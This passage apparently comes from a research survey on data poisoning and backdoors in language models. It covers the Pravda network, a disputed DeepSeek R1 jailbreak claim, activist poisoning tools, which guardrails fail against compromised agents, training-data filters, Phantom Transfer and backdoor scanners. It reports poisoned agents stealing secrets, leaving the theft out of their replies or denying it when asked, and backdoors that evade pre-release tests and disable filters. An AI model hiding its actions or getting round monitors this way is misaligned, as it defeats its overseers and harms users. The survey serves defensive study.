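The network's share of the data is also small. A single Common Crawl release covers about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of it before filtering. They could still do harm, since planted comments measurably shifted a small model's preferences at half that rate. But those comments all argued for the same few preferences, while the Pravda sites cover whatever is in the news.

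Blocking the Pravda network's sites wouldn't necessarily keep its claims out of training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda sites. A claim could enter a training corpus through such an article, or through the Russian outlets that the network copies. So even if a model had clearly learned one of these claims, it might not have learned it from Pravda.

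### Did someone backdoor DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne state that attacks on AI integrity are already happening. As an example, they say that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer used for training. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post for the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN.

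Pliny had published a repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. In January 2025, someone prompted DeepSeek's R1 to research what Pliny had written about "liberating" AI models and then liberate itself the same way. R1 dropped its usual restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny write that the prompt didn't need a live internet connection and worked only because DeepSeek had trained the model on the repository.

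They don't provide evidence for either part of that explanation. Their post reports no search of DeepSeek's training data, no passage from the repository that the model reproduced from memory, and no test with web search switched off. The prompt told the model to do research, so if search was on, R1 could have found the jailbreaks while answering. The post cites a tweet by Figueroa as confirmation, but the tweet only repeats the claim.

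Even if search was off, there are possible explanations other than a backdoor. The model could have learned who Pliny was from news stories and social media, and then played the part of a liberated AI. Or its safeguards may have been weak enough that a similar request without Pliny's name would have worked. Figueroa and Pliny also point out that Dominick Romano, who hosts discussions about AI, predicted in July 2024 that poisoned data would take about six months to show up in new models. The timing fits his prediction, but it would fit just as well if the model had found the repository through search.

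The first of the four steps is certain because the repository was public. The second and third are plausible because developers commonly train on public code, but the post doesn't demonstrate either step or show that training on the repository caused the jailbreak. The jailbreak could have come from training or live search, so Banerjee and Aarne's account of a successful backdoor is stronger than the evidence supports.

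Researchers could still test the claim, because DeepSeek published R1's weights. Running the model offline would rule out live search. They could then replace Pliny's name with an invented one to see whether the name mattered. They could also prompt the model with the opening words of unusual passages from the repository to see whether it had memorised the rest. To show that the repository caused the behaviour, they would ideally compare R1 with a similar model trained without the repository, which only DeepSeek could easily make.

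### Activists who publish bad data for crawlers

Some people openly try to spoil training data, often because they object to AI companies taking their work or to AI development in general. Nightshade, which University of Chicago researchers released in 2024, lets artists alter their pictures in ways that people barely notice but that mislead image generators during training. "Tarpits" such as Nepenthes trap crawlers in endless pages of generated nonsense. Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to direct crawlers to code with subtle errors.

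All of this material is online, and server logs record whether crawlers fetch it. Nightshade corrupted image generators in tests, but its developers had trained those models on altered pictures themselves. No one has publicly demonstrated that any of these projects has changed a model that a company released.

Tarpit nonsense seems the least likely to work, because quality filters screen for such text. Souly and colleagues did plant a backdoor with gibberish, but that gibberish always followed the same trigger, and random nonsense has no such pattern for a model to learn.

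Faulty code that looks normal has a better chance of getting into training data. But activists who want to make a model worse at programming in general would have to publish more of it as training sets grow, since Halder and colleagues found that this kind of damage depends on the share of poisoned data. Code that repeats one mistake might have more effect, at least on that mistake, than code with many unrelated ones.

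Activists could test whether their pages reach models by adding a harmless invented fact that appears nowhere else. If a later model reproduced the fact with web search switched off, its developer had almost certainly trained it on the material. That would establish the first three steps and a very small version of the fourth, but it wouldn't show that the faulty code had made the model worse at programming.

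## Which guardrails fail against a compromised model, and which still work?

Developers can't count on keeping poison out of their training data, and clean training doesn't reliably remove what gets in. A compromised model may therefore reach its users with only the platform's guardrails to limit the harm. The argument that guardrails can't do this runs as follows:

1. Guardrails look for bad requests and forbidden content.
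2. A compromised model can misbehave when it receives an ordinary request.
3. Its response may contain nothing that breaks a rule.
4. Guardrails therefore don't work against compromised models.

The conclusion covers every guardrail and every compromised model, which is more than the premises support.

Most filters screen content. For example, *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) presents an open-source platform that checks for harmful content, attempts to manipulate the model (such as jailbreaks and prompt injection), and leaks of private data. But some guardrails ignore content and check whether an agent has permission to do what it proposes.

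Experiments provide good evidence that ordinary requests can set off a backdoor. Triggers have included a word in a file path, the current year and the presence of a tool. The exception is a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because someone still has to make the harmful request.

Whether a compromised model's response breaks a rule depends on the payload, the behavior the attacker planted. Weapon-making instructions break a content rule whether or not a trigger produced them, but a biased product recommendation usually doesn't. A permission check can block a command that uploads a password file, even if the command contains no forbidden words.

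### System prompts

An operator might try to suppress a backdoor by telling the model not to misbehave. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) tested this at the software security company JFrog in *Model-as-a-Trojan*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model to steal a secret, such as a password, from the computer it runs on. Whenever the model had a command-line tool, it stole the secret at the start of the conversation, then answered the user normally.

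The model stole the secret in all 20 trials, which combined four system prompts prohibiting this kind of behaviour with five tool-calling formats. When asked afterwards what it had run, it didn't disclose the theft in any of ten trials. These results come from one model with one payload, but there is little reason to expect an instruction to override behaviour that training has made almost certain.

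Prompts are weak protection for agents in general. *AIRGuard* (2026) compared a security policy written into the prompt with a separate program that enforces the policy on each action. The prompt reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 17%, and the program reduced it to 4%. A policy in the prompt relies on the model to follow it, which makes even less sense when the model itself may be compromised.

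### Input and output filters

An input filter can't screen for a trigger that the defender doesn't know. Even a known trigger is hard to remove if it also appears in normal requests. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* points out that an operator can't strip normal file paths from requests without making the agent less useful. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses an input filter that checks only for suspected triggers, not for harmful requests, but someone has to supply those triggers first.

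Boisvert and colleagues tested a poisoned-environment attack that should be easier for filters to catch, because its trigger was an injected instruction, which a prompt-injection filter should recognise. They tried two guardrail models that read the agent's inputs and actions and ended the task if they found a problem. On shop tasks, the attack still succeeded every time. On website tasks, its success rate fell from 91.7% to 84.6% with one guardrail and rose to 92.7% with the other.

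The guardrails did better in one of the team's other tests. A 3-billion-parameter agent, poisoned on shop tasks and then moved to airline tasks, leaked data 54.6% of the time without a guardrail and 36.8% with one. The same guardrail did not reduce leaks similarly for the 7-billion-parameter agent. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the failures to judging each step in isolation. A customer-service agent routinely handles addresses and payment details, so whether sending them somewhere is theft depends on what the customer asked for.

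Output filters have a better chance against a model that complies with harmful requests, because they don't need to know why it complied. Wang and Li's filter is a language model that classifies a text as safe or unsafe. It calculates

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / [e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe)]

where the two z values are the model's scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe". The filter blocks the text if p(unsafe) reaches a threshold that the operator sets.

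Wang and Li compared how well guard models detect harmful answers in English, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that are flagged. Average scores ranged from 56.8 to 88.5 out of 100, with their own model highest. A filter with 88.5% on both measures would miss about one harmful answer in nine. The test answers didn't come from backdoored models, but a filter that reads only the text should do about as well on answers that do.

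A stricter threshold doesn't help against biased answers. If a biased answer gets the same p(unsafe) as an honest one, lowering the threshold blocks both or neither. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned models, includes a backdoor that makes a model negative about one named person. Someone who compared hundreds of answers about that person might notice the pattern, but a filter that checks one answer at a time probably wouldn't detect it.

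Gibberish is easy to detect. Souly and colleagues identified it by its high perplexity, and an operator could run the same check on every answer. But blocking the gibberish still leaves the user without an answer, which is what the attacker wanted. To provide one, the operator would have to send the request to a different model.

A filter that checks only an agent's replies can miss the attack entirely. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their poisoned agents, when set to always choose the most likely next token, never mentioned the theft of credentials in their replies. Given the same malicious tool call and its result, the original model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The poisoned agents had learned to stay silent from training examples whose replies left the call out, with no separate reward for hiding it.

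### Account limits and routine tests

Limits and bans are designed for cases where the user is the attacker. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, trained a detector that sorts user sessions into normal use and eight kinds of abuse by users, including jailbreaks, stolen accounts and attempts to copy the model. When a programmer's ordinary file path sets off a backdoor, the programmer is the victim, and banning them would only add to the damage. Account controls can still help against a jailbreak backdoor, since the people who exploit it have to keep sending harmful requests.

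Routine tests before release miss a backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues used four benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and safety to compare poisoned models with a model fine-tuned on the same conversations without the poison. The scores didn't distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one, and on one benchmark the poisoned models scored higher. Haryati and Zychlinski's model attempted the theft only when it had a command-line tool, so anyone who tested it as a plain chatbot would have found nothing wrong.

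Routine tests can still reveal a bias that needs no trigger, and tests designed to search for hidden backdoors may do better.

### Checking what the agent does

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* makes the strongest case for guardrails. Since nobody can guarantee clean training data, it recommends monitoring actions before they run as the more practical defence. Whatever the trigger is, the agent has to execute a command to do the damage. The paper lists several ways to stop it:

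- sandboxing, which isolates the agent from the rest of the system
- least privilege, which gives the agent only the access it needs
- lists of permitted actions
- human confirmation for risky actions
- classifiers that screen each action

The paper argues for these measures without testing them, but other work shows how they operate. In *LivePI* (2026), a program intercepts each tool call and applies fixed rules to the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the session. The program then allows the call, holds it for a person to approve, or blocks it. *AGATE* (2026) ties each approval to one session and to the exact details of the call, and an approval can expire. Text that is merely worded as an approval has no effect. No language model takes part in these decisions, so a compromised model can't argue its way past them.

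A rule against sending files to unknown addresses works the same way whether a backdoor, an injected instruction or a mistake causes the attempt. This is true even if the system's designers didn't have a compromised model in mind. *Agentao* (2026), for example, describes software for running agents under a policy. It assumes that the model is unreliable but not malicious, and excludes attacks on training from its scope.

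Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor on tool calls from the conversations they had used to train their poisoned agents, not on calls the agents made. In the monitor, a small classifier rates each tool call as safe, suspicious or critical. It passes critical calls to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. On 10,007 calls, the recommended version and the classifier alone both caught every malicious call, but the recommended version wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone.

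All the malicious calls carried the same payload, so the 100% means that the monitor caught one obvious theft in many different conversations. The test didn't measure how it would handle a payload designed to avoid attention. The monitor may have done so much better than the guardrails that Boisvert and colleagues tried because uploading credentials to outside storage looks suspicious by itself, while sending customer data from a shop's system doesn't. Reading the whole conversation can't be the reason, because the classifier caught every theft without doing so.

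With a false-alarm rate of 1.73%, the monitor would also raise about 173 false alarms for every malicious call if one call in 10,000 were malicious. Having to confirm each flagged call could wear a person down. Pallakonda and colleagues expect people who run agents on their own machines to review calls at first, then switch to automatic approval once they trust the agent.

Least privilege avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack. Haryati and Zychlinski put their model in a sandbox that blocked all network traffic except one basic service. The model still leaked the secret with five of the six tool-calling formats they tried. When they restricted that service to approved destinations, the model attempted the theft as before, but nothing reached the attacker. A log recorded the refused attempts, though they note that this is useful only if somebody looks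 at it.

An agent can steal a secret only if it can both read it and send it to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* rates the risk highest when a self-hosted agent has both kinds of access in the same session. Separating them is therefore worthwhile even if the operator has no reason to suspect the model.

These measures have drawbacks. The full version of *AIRGuard* brought attacks down to 4% but also reduced its score for useful work from 86% to 75%. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, describes why it is hard to write a policy for each task: a loose policy leaves gaps, and a strict one blocks legitimate work. An agent can also do some harm using only the access its job requires. A coding agent needs to be able to change the user's project, so a sandbox around the project won't stop the agent from deleting it. A backup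 outside the sandbox would at least let the user restore it.

### Insecure code

Subtly insecure code is harder to stop than a harmful command. If the user asks for a login page and the agent writes one with a hidden flaw, the agent has taken only the action the user requested. The damage comes later, when someone runs the code on a system outside the agent's sandbox.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) shows what such a payload can look like. It studied coding agents that modify themselves and keep the changes that score best on a benchmark. After the researchers poisoned the benchmark, the best-scoring agent put a data leak into 12 of its 30 solutions to new tasks, and the code otherwise worked. The attack changed the agent without poisoning the model's weights, but a permission check would have the same difficulty with code from a poisoned model.

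*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* leaves open whether an outsider could plant this behaviour through pretraining data as durably as a fixed command. Earlier experiments with triggers for insecure code found that fine-tuning can plant a simpler form. The best defences are probably those that companies already use for code written by people, such as review, automated scans and limits on what the finished program can access. However, scanners are better at finding familiar mistakes than flaws tailored to one codebase.

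### The results together

The table applies when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Entries marked "tested" come from experiments on backdoored models, and the rest are inferences from how each guardrail works.

| Guardrail | Gibberish | Help with harmful requests | Slanted answers | Harmful command | Subtly insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Fails (tested) | Probably fails |
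| Input filter | Fails | Can work | Fails | Mostly fails (tested) | Fails |
| Output filter | Detects it, but can't supply an answer | Can work | Fails | Mostly fails (tested) | Finds familiar flaws at best |
| Account limits and bans | Fail | Can help | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Routine tests before release | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it if it needs a trigger | Miss it (tested) | Miss it |
| Action checks and least privilege | No help | Little help | No help | Can work if strict (tested) | Little help |

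All the tested entries are for harmful commands, because success is easy to measure when a command either runs or doesn't. Evidence on slanted answers would be especially useful, since the guardrails protect least against them and every entry in that column is inferred.

### Models without a platform

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home may have none of these guardrails, because no company filters requests, watches for unusual activity or withdraws the model if a problem is found. Haryati and Zychlinski point out that no single vendor can patch a backdoor that is distributed with the weights. *Kerkoporta* adds that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors, and that agents often run with all of their user's privileges.

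The copy that people download may also come from someone other than the original developer. Pallakonda and colleagues point to volunteers who compress popular models to fit on ordinary computers. Whoever compresses a model can add a backdoor, and many local users run only the compressed version.

One defensive advantage of running the weights locally is that the user can monitor the model's internal activations. Customers who reach a closed model over the internet can't do this, because the activations stay on the provider's servers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the activations for departures from normal patterns as the model runs. It needs only about 200 clean examples and no knowledge of the trigger. Local users can also add open-source filters and a sandbox, but they have to know about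 all these tools and set them up.

### When the filter is a trained model too

Many filters are language models, so an attacker can poison them too. Wang and Li built their filter by fine-tuning an existing 14-billion-parameter model. *ToxScreen* includes a backdoor that makes a model label harmful requests as safe when a trigger is present. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked a filter whose operator regularly retrains it on newly discovered jailbreaks. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the filter missed up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained the trigger.

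Two safeguards offer much less protection if they can fail together. Suppose a hidden trigger makes a model give harmful answers, and an independent filter catches 90% of them, so one in ten gets through. If the trigger also disables the filter, all of them get through. This could happen if the model and the filter were built on the same compromised base model or trained on the same poisoned text.

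The monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend uses a judge from the same model family, Qwen, as the poisoned agents. That made no difference in their experiment because the judge had no backdoor, but an attacker who had poisoned the developer's pretraining data might have affected both the judge and the agents. A judge from another developer reduces this risk, and fixed rules avoid it for the decisions they cover.

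### The case for defending the serving side

Lee argues that companies should concentrate on the serving side, meaning the systems that run a finished model for its users, for three reasons. First, a model's weaknesses are set once training ends, and changing them requires costly retraining. Second, the platform can observe all of its traffic and has well-tested controls. Third, those controls work with any model. A limit on requests, for example, doesn't depend on which model answers them.

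Lee writes about abusive users and lists no run-time defence against poisoned data or backdoors, because the training data and weights are frozen by then. The evidence for the detector is also limited, as Lee tested it on simulated sessions. It scored 0.993 out of 1 against the true labels but only 0.313 against the incomplete labels that a real safety team would have, so a company might be unable to tell how well its detector works.

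Still, the argument applies better to compromised models than Lee's own list suggests. If nobody can quickly repair the weights, the operator has to limit the damage outside the model. A provider that hosts an agent can inspect the model's tool calls across all its customers and may notice the same strange call recurring in unrelated projects. Once investigators identify a trigger or payload, the provider can block it across its service within hours while the developer works on a new model. The provider can do neither for copies that people have already downloaded.

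The serving platform can't check everything a model produces against what an uncompromised model would have produced. The claim that guardrails are ineffective is therefore fully true when the trigger is unknown and looks ordinary, the payload is something the user asked for, and the harm happens after the output leaves the platform. Triggered slanted answers and subtly insecure code meet these conditions. A harmful command doesn't, as long as someone other than the model controls what the agent can read, change and contact. Nobody has that control on a computer where the agent has its user's full privileges and every action runs automatically, so the claim is true there too.

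## Can poisoned data or a compromised model be found before release?

A developer who finds poisoned data or a compromised model before release doesn't have to rely on guardrails. The developer can search the training data for poison or test the finished model for planted behaviour. Someone who downloads a model usually can't see its training data, so they can only test the model.

### Filtering the training data

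Quality filters remove text that is repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language, so they are unlikely to remove a well-written poisoned comment on a respectable page.

Anomaly filters remove text that differs from the rest of the data. One kind compares how often each word occurs in a suspect dataset and in a trusted one, so a normally rare trigger word stands out if it appears in hundreds of samples. Another kind turns each sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for unusual clusters. Developers can also have a language model read the data and flag suspicious samples.

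These filters can work well against crude poison. Draganov and colleagues tried two of them on an existing backdoor dataset where every poisoned sample contained the same odd word. Both filters, one based on word counts and the other a language model, caught all the poisoned samples. In another dataset, where the poison concerned Israeli dishes, the word-count filter caught nothing, even after the team tuned it to the attack. A language model told what to look for still caught everything.

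To deal with planted comments, Graf and colleagues suggest three changes:

- **Separate handling of comments.** The software that extracts a page's text could drop user comments or put them through stricter filters than the article.
- **Provenance weighting.** Pages that let anyone post without an account could count for less in training.
- **Comparison of crawl snapshots.** If new user-submitted text has appeared on a page since the last crawl, the developer could treat the page as riskier.

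The paper doesn't test any of these defenses. Dropping all comments would block the route it studied, but it would discard useful discussions and wouldn't affect an attacker who publishes on their own site. If comments were given less weight, an attacker could compensate by posting more of them. Comparing snapshots would also flag many honest comments, and it can't help with a page the crawler hasn't visited before.

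Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record where and when they collected each web document, which model generated each synthetic one, and every change they made afterwards. A developer who found one poisoned document could use these records to trace others from the same source, though the records alone wouldn't reveal poison. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known malicious samples in the data from time to time. If the filters let those through, someone may have tampered with the filters.

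### What rewriting removes

Having a language model rewrite the data also removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues took pages with planted text that had already passed the filters, had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and checked what was left of the planted text.

| Planted text | What they checked for | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
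| A harmful answer to a request with a trigger | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A harmful answer to a request with a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated after a trigger | The word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |

Rewriting works against backdoors that depend on an odd string, because the string rarely survives. It does much less against poison written as ordinary statements. A faithful paraphrase would probably preserve the plain-prose rules about file paths that worked best in the agent experiment, although Graf and colleagues didn't test that kind of poison. The rewriting model also has to be clean, because a compromised one could add poison.

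### Looking for 250 documents among 100 million

Because poison is so rare, even a very accurate filter makes far more false accusations than correct ones. Suppose that 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and that a filter catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents. It then flags about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones. The probability that a flagged document is poisoned is

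P(poisoned | flagged) = (0.99 × 250) / (0.99 × 250 + 0.001 × 99,999,750) ≈ 0.25%

About one in 400 flagged documents is poisoned. At a minute per document, one person would need most of a working year to check all the flagged documents.

The developer could discard every document the filter flags without checking it. This would remove 0.1% of the corpus and leave two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. But the developer still couldn't easily tell whether anyone had attacked, because a corpus with no poison in it would produce almost the same 100,000 flags.

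Discarding does more harm if the filter is less precise, or if it wrongly flags mainly useful text such as security manuals. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the developer would lose five million documents.

An attacker can also respond to a good filter by publishing more poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume that, without a filter, 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each would be enough to poison it. With a filter that catches 99% of the poison, the attacker would need 29 million tokens. With one that catches 99.9%, the attacker would need 287 million tokens, or 250,000 documents, which is still less than 0.0003% of the corpus. But if about 4% of comments get through the ordinary filters first, the attacker would need more than six million posts to get 250,000 past them, so a filter this good would be a real obstacle.

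The calculation assumes that each poisoned document has an independent chance of getting through. In practice, an attacker can reuse a wording that passes, and a filter that recognises a wording will remove every copy. A filter's accuracy on known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how much of a new attack it would stop.

### Phantom Transfer

Phantom Transfer can get past such filters. The attack plants a preference, such as a love of Catholicism, through short answers that don't mention it. Draganov and colleagues removed references to the target in two passes. First they discarded answers that matched any of about 100 patterns, such as "Parliament" when the target was the United Kingdom. Then a second model rated each remaining answer three times for any sign of favouring the target, and they discarded the answer if any rating was above zero. The answers that were left looked like a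 dataset for teaching a model to be brief.

No filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned samples, not even a language model that had been given a description of the method and the target. The standard versions of the word-count and language-model filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean samples, respectively, so a flag was no evidence of poison.

The team then trained other models on the filtered data and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite religion, leader or country. The table gives the share of answers that named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

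| Target | Model trained | 10% removed at random | Informed filter | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Ronald Reagan | GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 | 50% | 56% | 44% |
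| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% in the smaller model, a larger effect than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the reductions marginal. But it brought the rate below 20% in only one of the eight cases, so it isn't a dependable defence either. With only 50 questions per figure, differences of ten points could be due to chance.

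The team also trained a classifier on poisoned samples from the same four targets, which no real defender would have. It chose the correct category out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Removing everything it flagged eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 mini, but the preferences for the other three targets remained between 34% and 56%.

Unlike most subliminal learning, the attack works even when the model that writes the data and the model trained on it come from different families. The team suspects that models learn similar associations between style and subject during pretraining, but hasn't identified which features of the text transmit the preference.

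The results are most worrying for a developer who gets a whole fine-tuning dataset from someone else or generates it with a model that might be compromised. Every sample in the main experiments was poisoned, and the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data, so it is poorly suited to someone trying to poison data by posting comments on the web. The experiments didn't test whether people reading the samples would notice a pattern that the filters missed.

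### How Microsoft's scanner works

If poison can get past the filters, the developer has to examine the model. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the payload. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. It has four steps:

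1. **Get the model to recite its training data.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur within the largest group, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
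3. **Rank the fragments.** It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the ten best candidates.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the answers enough.

The third step relies on three effects of a real trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, in the technical sense that the model uses the trigger tokens very little when it processes the other tokens. The output becomes more predictable, because the payload crowds out other answers. And the answer that the model would otherwise have given becomes unlikely. The scanner adds these up for a candidate *x*:

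L(x) = average over prompts of [γ × attention to x + δ × entropy of the output + ζ × log-likelihood of the normal answer]

Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and γ, δ and ζ are weights the researchers chose. A real trigger should make all three terms small, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest L.

For a fixed payload, the last step asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. If a candidate makes the model give nearly the same reply to all of them, it is probably a trigger. For insecure code, the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of the model's programs that have security flaws.

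The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that pieces of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor.

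### How well does it work?

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed hostile sentence (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The published results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed payloads. The difference between a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and one of 10% matters a great deal to anyone scanning a public repository of many thousands of models.

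The detection rate is also less general than it seems, because all 41 models with a fixed payload had the same trigger and the same hostile sentence. The models differed in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The test therefore shows that the scanner can find one kind of backdoor in many models, but it provides much less evidence about how many kinds the scanner can find.

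In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked a piece of the hostile sentence above the trigger. The scanner reported nothing, but a person reading its list of candidates might well have become suspicious. In the other two misses, the trigger was not on the list.

It is also unclear whether a model would memorise an outsider's poisoned examples well enough to recite them. The Microsoft team planted the fixed payload by poisoning half of the examples in a short final round of fine-tuning. Between 54% and 95% of the outputs from the first step then contained the trigger, depending on the model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the approach on their own backdoor, with the trigger in only about 5% of the training examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Poison in a pretraining corpus would make up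 a far smaller share of the data, and much more training would follow it.

Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model. It works best on payloads that are always the same, and it may miss some other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends it as one of several layers of defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore strings that nearly match the trigger, or choose a trigger that depends on context. The *Kerkoporta* agents attacked only if a particular tool was also available, which suggests that such a backdoor could be hard to find by putting strings in front of simple questions.

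### Other ways to search a model

Researchers on image recognition have long searched for triggers by choosing an output and adjusting a pattern step by step until adding it to any picture makes the model produce that output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains why this is harder with language models. Tokens can't change gradually, and the searcher doesn't know the payload. A search for the trigger and the payload together tends not to settle on either. Searching for a trigger also doesn't work if the attacker planted a general bias, because then there isn't one.

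An earlier scanner called BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on the assumption that a backdoored model, given a harmless prompt and the first token of the payload, will produce the rest. BAIT tries the possible first tokens and checks whether the model completes any of them with unusual confidence. This works only for fixed payloads. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT found 92% of the backdoors in one model family and 77% in another, compared with 100% and 83% for their own scanner.

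Triggers that are ideas, such as the belief that the year is 2028, are a separate problem because they have no fixed wording. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to use the model's activations to work backwards from a harmful action to the circumstances that cause it. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a second one that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. They then run other prompts through both models and calculate

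s(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where h stands for a layer's activations and the sum runs over all layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something on that prompt that the other model didn't learn.

Prompts related to the trigger score highly too, so a defender could get close to it without guessing it exactly. One of the team's backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and ordinary prompts about the books also stood out. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts for each model and measured how near the top the relevant ones came, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. For the top ten groups, the Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.74, compared with 0.01 for a random order. A backdoor that required two conditions at once scored 0.32.

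A defender still has to read the highest-scoring prompts and decide what they mean. The team also made sure the pool included a few subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such subjects, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for the name of one contractor's codebase.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) shows that a scanner can have a good detection rate and still be of little help in clearing a model for use. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. Going by these labels, a buyer could not have accepted the clean models without also accepting the fifth backdoored one.

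### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and someone else tries to find it without being told what it is. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this kind of work as feasible but labour-intensive. Language models can now do some of it.

Draganov and colleagues ran three automated audits on the models they had poisoned with Phantom Transfer. In the first, they used Petri, a framework in which one language model questions the model under test over many turns and another judges the conversation. In the second, they began the tested model's reply with a partial sentence, such as a declaration of loyalty, and had a judge read how the model continued it. In the third, they asked the model questions such as what its favourite thing was.

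Direct questioning, the simplest method, did best. When the model always favoured Reagan, the judge flagged a problem in 100% of these tests, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. Petri's scores hardly differed between poisoned and clean models, and the sentence completions gave mixed results.

The team also made a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. Direct questions and sentence completions were then much less effective, as one would expect, because the model behaves almost normally when auditors don't mention Reagan. Auditing worked against the simpler attack partly because the questions asked about favourites, which is a poor way to find a coding agent that leaks passwords.

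Banerjee and Aarne think testing only a model's outputs is unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, and recommend analysing the weights as well. They want developers to do both at every stage of training, which would at least narrow down when a problem appeared. Activation probes can help if the auditor has examples of the bad behaviour or a clean model for comparison.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose exercises in which outside security firms try to poison a developer's models on separate test systems. The attackers would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, and lose some of these advantages in each round until the defenders could stop them. The result would show how much protection a developer needs. But Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure how to run such an exercise for poisoned pretraining data, because the attack has to survive the whole development process before anyone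 can tell whether it worked.

### Is there a backdoor that nobody could find?

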